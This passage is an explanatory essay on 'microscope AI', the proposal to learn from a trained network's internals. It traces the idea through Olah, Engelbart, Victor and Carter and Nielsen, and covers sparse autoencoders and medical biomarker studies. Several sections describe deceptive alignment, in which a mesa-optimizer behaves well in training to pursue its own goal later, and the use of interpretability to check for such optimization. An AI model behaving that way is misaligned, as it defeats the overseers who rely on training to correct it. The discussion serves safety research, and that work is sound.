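# Microscope AI: where the proposal came from and the case made for it

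## What is microscope AI?

Microscope AI is a proposal for getting knowledge out of a powerful machine-learning model without letting the model act or answer questions. People would train the model to predict some body of data, examine its internals to find out what it has learned about that data, and then use the findings to make their own decisions. The idea comes from Chris Olah, a researcher known for his work on visualizing neural networks, and it reached AI safety researchers in 2019. It appealed to them because people might gain much of the benefit of a very capable AI system while avoiding the dangers of a system that pursues goals in the world.

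### Training, prediction and the inside of a network

A neural network does simple arithmetic in a series of layers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or a code for each word in a sentence. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next, until the last layer produces an answer. The answer depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that the layers multiply by, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, the parameters are random and the answers are useless. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network an example, measures how far its answer is from the right one (this measure is called the loss), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller.

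After enough rounds, the answers become good, though nobody has written down a rule for telling a dog from a cat. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, write in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Alex Mallen of the safety group Redwood Research put it more simply in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*: "you're sort of growing it."

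A predictive model is a network trained only to predict data, such as the next word of a text or a missing measurement. Training scores its predictions on how well they match the data, and not on anything that happens in the world afterwards. For next-word prediction, the loss is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. The loss is about 0.7 if *p* was 0.5, and about 4.6 if *p* was 0.01. To get a low average loss over billions of sentences, a model has to learn a lot of grammar and many facts, so its internals might be worth studying.

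As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers. These lists are the network's representations of the input. A feature is a property of the input that the network detects and encodes in these representations, such as a curve or a dog's head. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public collection of pictures showing what individual neurons respond to, gives the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network. A researcher might describe this neuron as a car detector, built from a wheel detector and a window detector in an earlier layer.

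Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what a trained network has learned by examining its insides. (Texts from 2019 and 2020 often call them "transparency tools".) Looking at neurons one at a time is the obvious method, and it runs into trouble because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each list of numbers *a* as a sum

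*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

in which each *d* is the direction that stands for one candidate feature, each *f* is that feature's strength, and nearly all the *f*'s are zero. The bet is that any one input involves few features. A sentence about Einstein may involve relativity and one about omelettes may involve eggs, but hardly any sentence needs both.

Nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find, so the features come without names, and researchers have to guess what each one means from the passages where it is strong. One feature in DeepMind's collection seemed to respond to idioms. The collection holds more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap, for two language models that were small even by 2024 standards.

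Researchers usually test a guess about a feature by changing the feature and seeing what happens. Anthropic did this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" were active. When the researchers subtracted them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in the concept "green", the line ended in "green". They had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, but these results suggested that it did. The researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

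### The two steps

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, gives the procedure in its standard form:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model performs no optimization.
2. Use the tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

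Optimization here means searching among options for those that score well on some objective, as a chess program searches among moves. A weather model that estimates the chance of rain is predicting, but it would be optimizing if it also searched for the forecast most likely to make people stay indoors. The worry is that training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that runs such a search with an objective of its own, and people are meant to halt at the first step if they find anything like one. Anthropic's couplet is a reason to take this check seriously, because Claude's developers did not expect to find it picking a word in advance and writing towards it. Claude has had more training than a pure predictor, but it also writes one word at a time.

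The second step depends on the claim that something inside any network that predicts its data well must track the regularities in that data, so a person who can read the network with the tools can learn them too. Hubinger calls this the basic insight behind the proposal and credits Olah with it.

Nobody ever deploys the model, that is, uses it for its outputs or actions. The people inspecting it still have to run it, because a representation exists only while the network is processing some input. They feed it examples and record what its layers compute, and they use its final answer only as a sign that the model has learned something.

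### Agents, tools and microscopes

Most discussion of advanced AI concerns either agents or tools. An agent chooses actions in the world to bring about some result, such as trading shares or running a laboratory. A tool or oracle AI takes no action of its own, and people use its outputs, such as answers or translations. Hubinger's earlier post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which gives his own reading of what Olah believes, distinguishes microscope AI from both because its usefulness would come from people looking inside it.

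Olah's example is Google Translate. Someone who uses it to translate an English sentence into Hungarian doesn't learn any Hungarian. To translate well, the system must have learned a great deal about how the two languages work, but that knowledge is stored in its parameters, where linguists can't read it. People now use Google Translate as a tool, and a microscope would be an interface that gave them access to the linguistic knowledge inside it.

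Anthropic's work on Claude gives a small example of what such an interface might show. When researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. This is a fact about Claude, and it is an open question whether it also reflects a fact about English, French and Chinese. Microscope AI is only worth having if findings about a model often turn out to be true of the subject it has learned about as well.

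The two texts differ on who acts on the knowledge. The 2019 post allows for using it "in some automated way", while the 2020 paper mentions only human decision-making. An automated system that acts on the knowledge would need its own safety argument, so the version in which people make the decisions is easier to defend.

### An example from medicine

A project published in January 2026 applies the idea to patient data. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, to predict the next element in human DNA sequences and then to reconstruct the sequences. The data included the short fragments of DNA that float in the blood, along with methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then fitted a classifier to Pleiades' representations, using blood from 81 people, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

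A doctor who uses a model's outputs sends in a blood sample and gets back a prediction of whether the patient has Alzheimer's. That may be all the doctor wants, but it doesn't show what in the blood indicated the disease.

Goodfire's researchers took up that question in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. They ran a sparse autoencoder on the model's last layer and traced most of the classifier's performance to nine features, all strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. They had instead expected to see methylation, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's.

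They then set the big model aside and built a simple statistical formula from 11 measurements of fragment length. It scored 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. The score is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. A formula built the same way from methylation scored 0.55. So someone who studies a network's insides gets an idea they can test and apply without the network.

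With so few people, the plausible range for that 0.78 runs from 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire also grants that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes the broader objection that interpretability is about interpreting the model, not the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes more mildly that a mechanism found in a model gives scientists a hypothesis, which they should test independently of the interpretability work and, where they can, of the model itself.

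The milder conclusion fits the evidence better, since some findings do survive such tests. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests. From 4,285 features, they kept 397 that were linked to at least one later diagnosis. Of the 4,463 links they found among 14,652 patients, 74% held up at a second site without retuning. These are associations, not causes, and only about a quarter of them survived adjustment for other possible explanations. One imaging feature, somewhere around the liver and bile ducts, was linked to 96 of the 141 diagnoses in the study, but nobody can yet say what it is.

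Both projects correspond to the second of Hubinger's steps. Checking the models for optimization was no part of either one.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger judges each of his eleven proposals by how affordable and how useful it would be, and by two questions about safety.

Outer alignment is about whether a model that did as well as possible on its training objective would be a model we want. The *Glyph* study offers a small example of an objective that falls short. Holland and colleagues had to use the diagnosis codes in hospital records as a stand-in for disease, and they point out that codes can be late, wrong or missing. A model with a perfect score on such data would predict who will receive a code. It would rate a sick person who never sees a doctor as low-risk, and more training on the same records would not fix that, because the model's predictions already match the codes.

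Inner alignment concerns whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on or some other goal that happened to go along with it. Suppose an engineer trains a robot to find its way out of mazes, and every training maze has a green sign over the exit. A robot that heads for exits and one that heads for green signs get identical scores. If the sign is later hung in a dead end, the second robot goes there. The training objective was fine, but that robot learned a different one. In the most worrying case, deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer behaves well during training in order to pursue its different goal later.

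For inner alignment, other proposals try to make sure that a model optimizes for what people intended, whereas microscope AI tries to keep the model from optimizing at all. Hubinger is doubtful about its outer alignment because of a theoretical argument that perfect prediction could itself involve deceptive optimization, though he leaves open whether this would ever happen in practice.

### Two things with similar names

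OpenAI Microscope, the source of the car detector above, is a website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight vision models, released in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020). OpenAI built it so that researchers who read a claim about a neuron can look that neuron up in seconds. It is a reference work for people who study networks and involves no plan for how to use a powerful AI system. Confusing it with microscope AI is understandable, because Olah is among the website's contributors and it came out between Hubinger's two texts.

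The other source of confusion is that people call any interpretability tool a microscope. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) "acts as a microscope for the Gemma family of language models" and is meant to help people audit and debug models already in use, for instance by finding places where a model's stated reasoning differs from its internal state. Anthropic writes of building an "AI microscope" in the same sense. These tools are used to study the model itself, whereas microscope AI uses the tools and the trained model together to study whatever the data describe. The AMIR Lab at Georgia Tech uses the word in this second sense when it proposes to turn biological AI models into "digital microscopes" for learning about biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also distinguishes between using interpretability to learn from a model and using it to audit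 and control the model, but without the microscope metaphor.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "microscope AI" more loosely, for any use of interpretability to discover knowledge, with no check for optimization. One of its examples is a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero would fail the check in Hubinger's first step, because it searches among moves for the ones that win.

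## Where did the idea of learning from a network's insides come from?

The idea of learning from a network's insides came before anyone thought of using it for safety. It grew out of an ambition to build computers that help people think better. The researchers who brought that ambition to neural networks worked mainly on visualization and interface design.

### Tools for thought

Douglas Engelbart, a researcher at the institute SRI, described this ambition in an influential report to the US Air Force, *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complicated problem, understand it and solve it. He imagined an architect designing a building on a steep hillside with the help of a computer, which Engelbart nicknamed the "clerk". The architect makes all the design decisions. When he points at two spots on a screen, the clerk works out the distance between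 them, and when he enters the thickness of a wall, the clerk redraws the scene. The clerk also calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

Engelbart treated the person and the equipment as a single system. He argued that how far people get with their basic abilities depends on their artifacts, methods, training and language. By language he meant the concepts people use to picture the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts. So a computer might change the concepts people think with, as well as speed up their calculations. The architect's clerk only works out the consequences of what people have entered, and nobody would study it to learn a new principle of architecture.

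The mathematician Richard Hamming contributed a different part of the idea. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, Hamming (1980) asked why mathematics describes the physical world so well. One of his partial answers was that evolution favored minds with good models of their surroundings, which would also explain why people think badly about things much smaller or larger than themselves. He noted that dogs can smell odors that people can't, and said the remark "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think" should therefore not surprise anyone. Hamming thought evolution explained only a small part of why mathematics works so well, and his remark about unthinkable thoughts is an aside based on an analogy with the senses.

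Bret Victor, an interface designer, developed this idea further in "Media for Thinking the Unthinkable", a talk he released in May 2013. People can't hear ultrasound, but they can see it by connecting a microphone to an oscilloscope. They can't see cells or galaxies unaided, so they build microscopes and telescopes. Victor's reply to Hamming was that people can also build tools that adapt unthinkable thoughts to the minds they have. In a note published with the talk, *An Ill-Advised Personal Note about "Media for Thinking the Unthinkable"*, Victor (2013) gave the example of Claude Shannon, who introduced information theory in 1948. Victor wrote that even Shannon would have been nothing without tools, and listed the ones he saw in Shannon's paper, including probability theory and calculus.

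Engineers can build an oscilloscope because they already understand sound, but it's much less clear how anyone would build an instrument for a thought nobody has had. Neural networks offered a possible way around this problem, because training can produce a useful representation that no person designed.

### Olah's telescope

Chris Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015) came mostly out of an internship at Google. Olah quoted both Hamming and Victor in it, and he thanked the writer and physicist Michael Nielsen for notes on Victor's work. (Nielsen's undated *Working notes on cognitive tools*, which may or may not be the notes in question, give telescopes and microscopes as old examples of such tools.)

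Olah began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that stores each image as 784 numbers. He drew a diagram linking each raw image to the ones most like it, and the different digits were tangled together, but they were much better separated when he drew the same diagram using a trained network's inner layer. In learning to tell digits apart, the network had produced a version of the data that was easier for a person to understand. Olah thought this would often be true, because real-world data is usually too complicated to look at directly and a network's higher-level representations of it tend to be "simpler and calmer".

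His most ambitious example was a map of Wikipedia. It used paragraph vectors, a technique from *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (Le and Mikolov, 2014). Each text gets its own list of numbers, which training adjusts to help a network predict the words in that text. Articles that use similar words for similar purposes end up with similar lists. To place a new article, one adjusts only its list and keeps the rest of the network fixed.

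Dai, Olah and Le (2015), in *Document Embedding with Paragraph Vectors*, did this for 4.49 million English articles. Olah then mapped a random sample with t-SNE, which plots each article as a dot and tries to keep near neighbors close together. Most of the map was sports, music, films, species and science. The size of the sports region surprised Olah, but it made sense to him afterwards because every athlete, team, stadium and season may have its own article. The large regions contained smaller ones for tennis, Bollywood films and human proteins, although the network hadn't been given any of these categories, large or small.

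Olah argued that the network was needed because flattening the raw data would have shown only its geometry, whereas a network's representation reveals the underlying structure and sometimes "the very meaning of the data". The tests in the technical paper support him only in part. Dai and colleagues tested how often various methods could pick which of two articles was more closely related to a third, so guessing would be right half the time. On 172 questions that they wrote by hand, paragraph vectors, which come from a trained network, scored 93.0% and a weighted count of each article's words scored 86.0%. On 19,876 questions generated from Wikipedia's own categories, the two scored nearly the same, at 78.8% and 78.3%. Neither test measured how good a map each method would make, and Olah wasn't sure that his map was "terribly useful". He called it a starting point and a proof of concept. Others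 took up this kind of map, and *Wikipedia2Vec* (2018) came with a website where anyone could explore vectors for words and Wikipedia entries in 12 languages.

Olah compared this to looking through a telescope. Someone who watches how a telescope magnifies the night sky learns about the telescope, but what they learn about the stars is the remarkable part. Researchers had already tried to visualize neural networks to understand the networks. He proposed the "converse idea" of using neural networks to visualize data, which he thought was equally important and almost entirely unexplored. Microscope AI is a version of this idea with a much more powerful network and much better ways of looking inside it.

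### Scratches on the lens

The comparison also suggests how things can go wrong. A scratched telescope shows a line across the sky, and the viewer has to work out that the line isn't really there. Olah's third case was a flaw of this kind. Google researchers had built a system that translated English into French with two networks. One read the English sentence word by word and turned it into a single list of numbers, and the other wrote the French sentence from that list. When Olah mapped these lists, he found that sentences were grouped mainly by their first word rather than by meaning, as one might expect.

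He offered two explanations. The system was about to write its first French word when he took the reading, so it may have been emphasizing what it needed at that point. The first word may also be the hardest to translate, since for every later word the system can use the previous one. Either way, this is a fact about one translation system at one moment and has little to do with English or French. It came to light only because the picture was surprising, and a less surprising one might have been mistaken for a discovery about language.

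Comparing networks can help. Every training run produces a new representation, even with the same data, and two of them can look very different for trivial reasons, for example because two neurons have swapped places. Olah's remedy was to throw away the positions and keep only the distances. Given inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, he measured the distance between each pair inside a representation and put the results in a table:

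*D* = [ *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) ]

If two networks give the same table, they represent the same inputs as alike, whatever their individual neurons are doing. He could then map each network as a dot, placing networks with similar tables close together. A pattern that appears in only one network is probably specific to that network. A pattern that appears in several is harder to interpret, because networks that learned from the same data will also have picked up the same quirks.

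Olah's boldest claim was that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". In a footnote, he defended it against people who want to replace neural networks with something easier to understand, such as support vector machines, an older method for sorting examples into classes. You understand support vector machines, he wrote, but you don't understand how visual recognition works. If support vector machines could do visual recognition, you would understand it. He concluded that they can't, and that neither can any other model you really understand. He was "pretty serious" about this argument, though he didn't offer it as a proof.

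The argument doesn't work as it stands, because a person can know how a method works in general without knowing what a particular model trained by that method has learned. A more plausible, narrower claim is that anyone who could fully explain why a model's predictions are right would have to know what about the data makes them right. This is encouraging for people who hope to learn from models, but it also means that a model of a very hard subject is likely to be very hard to understand.

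Olah argued that microscopes work well because very small things look enough like ordinary things for human eyes to make sense of them. Most data isn't like that, and simple ways of turning it into a picture lose nearly everything, much as replacing a photograph with its average color would. He wished for a sense that would let physicists see particle collisions as clearly as they see images. He thought learned representations were essential to this, despite the difficulty that no one had designed them to suit the human brain. He expected machine learning to move on from data that people understand, such as photographs and speech, to data that they don't. People could then use the models to understand that data, or "surrender entire modalities" to computers.

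### Subtracting one word from another

Olah's clearest example of learning about data from a network's numbers involves arithmetic on words. A network trained on a language task gives each word a list of a few hundred numbers, its word vector. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The differences between vectors turn out to carry meaning too:

*v*(woman) − *v*(man) ≈ *v*(queen) − *v*(king)

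Made-up vectors with two numbers each, the first for gender and the second for royalty, show how this can happen. Let man be (1, 5), woman (4, 5), king (1, 9) and queen (4, 9). Subtracting man from woman gives (3, 0), and so does subtracting king from queen. The subtraction cancels whatever the two words in a pair have in common and leaves a direction for gender. In real vectors, nobody assigns a meaning to each number, the direction usually runs across many numbers, and the two differences match only approximately.

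A simple way to find which words lie furthest along a direction *d* is to multiply each word's numbers by those of *d*, pair by pair, and add up the results. Olah looked at the extremes in a set of vectors that researchers at Stanford had trained on Wikipedia. The most masculine words had to do with the military and extremism, leadership ("boss", "manager") and sports ("midfielder"). The most feminine had to do with reproduction, romance, healthcare ("nurse") and entertainment ("actress"). He got directions for age in the same way, for example by subtracting "girl" from "woman". Words at the adult end included "victory", "senate" and "decisive", and those at the child end included "choir", "comics" and, less predictably, "heir" and "throne".

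Olah explained that the method takes the difference between the language surrounding "man" and the language surrounding "woman", and finds the other words around which language shifts most in the same way. So the result that "manager" is a masculine word describes how people write on Wikipedia, not men, women or managers themselves. He noted that vectors trained on news reports would give different answers, and he assumed that nineteenth-century novels would give different answers again. The results also depend on how well the model is trained.

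He hoped that sociologists would use the trick, because it quantifies things that people otherwise know only from impressions and anecdotes. His lists are also impressions, since he grouped the words by eye and had no independent measure of gender in Wikipedia to check them against. But they are a small example of microscope AI, because a person who reads the network's internal numbers gets a claim about the text that others can test.

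### The font tool

Shan Carter and Nielsen connected this work to Engelbart's in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), an essay in the online journal Distill. They contrasted two views of what computers are for. In the first, which they called cognitive outsourcing, a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. They observed that people who imagine future AI this way often picture an oracle. They preferred the second view, in which computers change the concepts and operations people think with. Algebra changed how people think about geometry in this way after Descartes showed in 1637 how to turn one into the other. Photoshop does it in a small way, since its users routinely think about applying a clone stamp to a layer, which nobody could have done before clone stamps and layers existed.

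Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel picture of a letter contains 4,096 pixel values. James Wexler had trained a network to produce these values from just 40 numbers, known as latent variables. He used an existing collection of more than 50,000 fonts from the open web, and training adjusted the network until it could closely reproduce each font from some choice of the 40 numbers. Forty numbers are too few to store every letter pixel by pixel, so the network had to learn regularities in how fonts work. Other choices of the numbers produced fonts that weren't in the collection.

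To make a font bolder, Carter and Nielsen took some bold fonts and some ordinary ones and found the 40 numbers for each. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

*b* = (average of the bold fonts) − (average of the ordinary fonts)

They called *b* the bolding vector. If *z* is the list of 40 numbers for any font, then *z* + *tb* is the list for a bolder version, and raising *t* makes it bolder still. (In this model the addition was slightly more complicated, because every list had to keep the same length.) The method is Olah's subtraction with averages in place of single words. Averaging helps because each font's peculiarities tend to cancel out over several fonts. Users could make their own tools the same way, such as a control for serifs, the small strokes at the ends of letters, by dragging 5 to 10 fonts with serifs into one box and 5 to 10 without them into another.

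The results were crude. Letters pushed too far towards bold had rough edges and lost their serifs, and many of the network's fonts had a capital Q with no tail. But Carter and Nielsen were interested in how the letters got bolder. An amateur might thicken a letter by adding pixels all around its edge, which soon fills in the enclosed space at the top of a capital A. Professional designers take care to preserve that space because it keeps the letter legible. The font tool also preserved it, by moving the bar of the A down and thickening the inside of the strokes more slowly than the outside. It kept letters at roughly the same height too, as professionals do. The network had learned both rules from the fonts, without anyone programming them in.

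So a network can learn principles of a craft from examples alone, but microscope AI also needs a way to get them out. Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the principle was "merely implicit in the model". They had noticed it by comparing the tool's output with professional fonts, not from the 40 numbers, and designers already knew it. They wanted models that would identify which of the things they had learned were important and display them explicitly, but they thought this was a long way off.

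### What an average picks up

They were also unsure why the bolding vector worked. Designers thicken fonts with serifs quite differently from fonts without them, so it wasn't obvious why adding the same 40 numbers should suit both. An average of bold fonts also contains everything those fonts tend to share, including features unrelated to boldness.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, had already run into this problem with faces. White made a smile vector by subtracting the average of unsmiling faces from the average of smiling ones in CelebA, a large set of labeled photographs. Using it to remove a smile also made the face more masculine. About 53% of the women in the photographs were smiling but only about 40% of the men, so the average smiling face was also more female. When White repeated some of the photographs so that smiles were equally common among men and women, the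 effect went away.

White couldn't always balance the data this way. A vector for making blurry pictures sharper also made them brighter, apparently because the people who labeled the photographs were more likely to call a dark picture blurry. The data had no labels for brightness, so White blurred a set of pictures himself and used the difference between the originals and the blurred copies, which didn't depend on the labelers' judgments.

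*Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) moved pictures of people of different races and genders along a direction for "attractive", and the faces converged on young white women with long blonde or red hair.

These results are faults to anyone who wants to edit photographs, but they are accurate findings about CelebA, where women do smile more often than men and the labels do tie attractiveness to being young, white and female. The risk is that people will mistake them for findings about faces in general. Once White had seen the problem, he knew which labels to check. But microscope AI would be most valuable with data that nobody understands, and there people may not know what to balance. Carter and Nielsen similarly wrote that people can often correct a known bias, but that no one yet knew how to be sure of finding every bias.

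They guessed that such vectors wouldn't last and that much better methods would arrive within a few years. But *Smiles in Profiles* (2022), a study of online marketplaces, still used a difference of averages to change the apparent race of a face in a photograph. It first balanced the two groups on other visible attributes, much as White had done.

### Victor's objection

Carter and Nielsen sent a draft to Victor, whose work had helped inspire this line of thought. He replied in an email, *using AI to augment human intelligence* (2017), that he was "opposed". In the draft, the network inferred the rule about enclosed space and the tool made "this" available to the user. Victor asked whether "this" meant the bold font or knowledge of the principle. He argued that a tool augments someone's intelligence only if that person, and not just the tool, ends up understanding the subject better.

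Victor borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Alan Kay. A prosthesis on a healthy limb makes the limb wither, whereas a bicycle multiplies what the rider's legs can do. Victor thought the font tool was a prosthesis and would produce ugly fonts for people who didn't know any better.

He was right about the font tool. Users can move a slider to make an A bolder for years without learning why its crossbar moved. Carter and Nielsen came close to agreeing when they called the principle implicit, though they kept the sentence he questioned in the published essay, where they also thanked him for his feedback. Microscope AI does much better by his test, because all it produces is human understanding.

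Some of Victor's other complaints also apply to microscope AI. Carter and Nielsen had compared their network to a scientific theory. Thermodynamics reduces some 10²³ molecules to a few variables such as temperature and pressure, and it led physicists in 1924 to predict a new phase of matter. Victor answered that scientists care most about the facts that don't fit, since a single wrong prediction can overturn a theory and point to a better one. People who use machine-learning models don't seem to treat errors that way. A network that draws a Q without a tail is still useful, so its success is weaker evidence that what it has learned is true.

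Victor also doubted that people should want machines to find deep principles for them. Endless theorems follow from any set of axioms, and people pursue the ones that matter to them for human reasons, such as beauty or medical need. A principle may become important just because a model found it. He feared that people would lose the ability to discover such principles themselves. Microscope AI leaves people to choose the data and decide what is worth reading, which answers part of this worry but not the fear of dependence.

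The two sides disagreed most about art. Carter and Nielsen wondered whether someone could discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on earlier paintings. They suggested that a powerful enough model might contain stronger abstractions than human experts have, but presented this as an aspiration beyond the models of the time. Victor asked why it would be good for a machine to discover cubism, when the beauty of cubism lies in what the artist communicates to the viewer. That is a fair question about painting, but it matters much less in medicine, where a patient doesn't mind who first noticed the pattern. The chess concepts from AlphaZero come closer to what Carter and Nielsen hoped for, though chess has fixed rules and a clear winner.

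In October 2019, Matuschak and Nielsen wrote in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* that it was hard not to be disappointed that computers had changed human thinking so much less than language and writing had. A month later, Hubinger presented microscope AI as a way to make advanced AI safer, an argument that appears in neither Olah's essay nor Carter and Nielsen's. In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah wrote that the idea was "deeply influenced" by Carter and Nielsen's thinking, and that Nick Cammarata had come up with the name.

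## Why did its proponents think trained networks could be studied like natural objects?

Olah got his lists of masculine and feminine words from a single direction in one set of word vectors, but Microscope AI would require people to be able to read much of what a powerful model knows about a subject. Olah saw a trained network as more like an organism than the black box it was usually taken to be in 2019. Nobody designs its parts, but he thought they were there and that patient observers could find and describe them.

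### A field more like biology

Machine-learning researchers mostly made progress by trying many changes to a model and keeping whatever raised its score on a standard test, often without knowing why it helped. Most sciences don't work like this. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger explains that Olah wanted a field that put understanding first. Many of its members would study what existing models do instead of building new ones, for example by cataloguing the small mechanisms that turn up in one network after another. Hubinger notes that this is effectively using models as microscopes already, so a field of this kind could make microscope AI more practical.

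Career incentives discouraged researchers from studying trained networks. Employers hired and promoted researchers for their conference papers, and conferences judged papers mostly by whether they set a new record on a benchmark. Someone who spent a year describing the neurons of an old model would have little work that counted toward a job or promotion. Olah founded Distill, the journal that published Carter and Nielsen's essay on the font tool, to change this. Distill accepted articles that only visualized a model or only explained an existing idea more clearly, and it could run the interactive diagrams that such work often needs. It was also set up like an ordinary academic journal so that authors would get credit for publishing there.

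Olah thought some machine-learning researchers would willingly switch to studying trained models. Few groups could afford to train the largest models, but he expected many could afford to study a trained one. He was only partly right, because small groups still can't access the internals of the biggest models.

Olah also wanted to recruit neuroscientists, who trace connections and circuits in animal brains, and systems biologists, who work out how proteins act on one another. Neural networks differ in detail from brains and protein systems, but he thought much of the expertise would carry over, such as standards of evidence for claims about circuits and a feel for recurring patterns. He told them to expect funding, plenty of undiscovered results and much easier experiments. The experiments are easier because a researcher can record every neuron in an artificial network at once, switch any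 of them off, and run the same input again.

### Reading a network as code

Unlike many people in AI safety, Olah believed that very strong interpretability was possible. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions that people can barely read. He imagined reversing this process for a neural network, recovering understandable code from its parameters. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network, whereas many interpretability methods only approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah was optimistic because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so he thought people willing to inspect every neuron could understand them all.

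Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked in the comments on Hubinger's post what "faithful" meant. Neural networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete, so he didn't see how the two could match exactly, or even in all their important elements. He suggested trying the idea first on a toy network of about 100 neurons.

Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team at OpenAI, replied that faithfulness comes in degrees. His working definition was that the readable version could replace the original network without changing the final accuracy. People could round the weights (the parameters that connect neurons) and delete any that made no difference, but they couldn't use a simpler model that behaved only roughly like the original. Goh also thought that people could understand continuous procedures well enough, and gave the example of SIFT, an algorithm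 people designed to find distinctive points in images. As for a toy test, the team was already working on a "fairly sophisticated vision model".

Goh's standard is useful because a team can clearly fail it. Taken literally, though, it's a little weaker than it sounds, because two programs can each get 90 out of 100 images right and still disagree about 20 of them if they make their mistakes on different images.

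### Clear, confused, then alien

Even if reverse compilation works on one vision model, it may not work on a much more powerful one. Olah drew a curve of how he thought interpretability changes as models get stronger.

The simplest models are easy to interpret. A linear regression might predict the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one number and its age by another, and anyone can see what those numbers mean. Somewhat larger models are hard to interpret. Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused approximations. As models grow further, their concepts become clearer. He had found InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers described in 2014, easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep improving until models reached roughly human performance, then to fall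 as their concepts stayed crisp but became increasingly alien.

Microscope AI depends heavily on the far end of this curve, since people have the most to learn from a model whose concepts they don't already share. Olah wrote in the comments that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, must have abstractions that human players lack. He hoped that people could understand such concepts with effort and would find them extremely useful. He had learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart even from ordinary vision models. Hubinger was more optimistic. He thought interpretability might fall at the far end only because people were studying the models unaided, and that a person with AI assistance might keep up.

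The evidence for the curve was thin. AlexNet and InceptionV1 differ in design as well as strength, and nobody had tested the part of the curve beyond human performance. Olah accepted that his approach might fail on models that use language, make plans or are very large. He replied that, as far as he knew, nobody in 2013 had expected this much progress on vision models, and that critics should be careful not to keep changing the standard for success. He also admitted that he was probably "more motivated by aesthetics than optimism".

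### Three claims about networks

In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out their case in *Zoom In*, a Distill article that began with the history of the microscope. The microscope seems to have languished as a scientific instrument for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. They thought that pictures of what neurons respond to might have brought the study of neural networks to a similar, if more modest, turning point. They also found the story reassuring, because some interpretability researchers worried that their work was too qualitative for others to take seriously, and the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too.

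They modeled their argument on Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of them survive in modern biology. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was "horribly wrong". Their own three claims were deliberately speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and often to a single neuron.
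2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand as well.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They called this universality.

Researchers at the time didn't agree on what interpretability should study or how to judge the results. Some wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted to test the methods on users. Olah and colleagues proposed to borrow from natural science by making falsifiable claims about networks. For instance, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they edit its weights. Hubinger recommended *Zoom In* to safety researchers because it made testable claims that people might be able to build a field on.

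### One feature and one circuit

Their best-supported example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that they called curve detectors. Each one responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. They tested this in several ways:

- They adjusted the pixels of an image to make one of the neurons fire as strongly as possible, and the result was a picture of curves. This shows cause and effect, because everything in the picture is there to make the neuron fire.
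- Photographs that made a neuron fire strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Photographs that made it fire moderately mostly contained imperfect curves or curves at slightly different angles.
- They drew artificial curves, straight lines and sharp corners. The neuron fired only for curves near its own angle, and not strongly for lines or corners.
- When they gradually rotated a photograph, one curve detector stopped firing and the next one in the family started. Together the family covers all 360 degrees.

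They then looked at how the network builds a curve detector. Leaving out a constant, a neuron in this network computes

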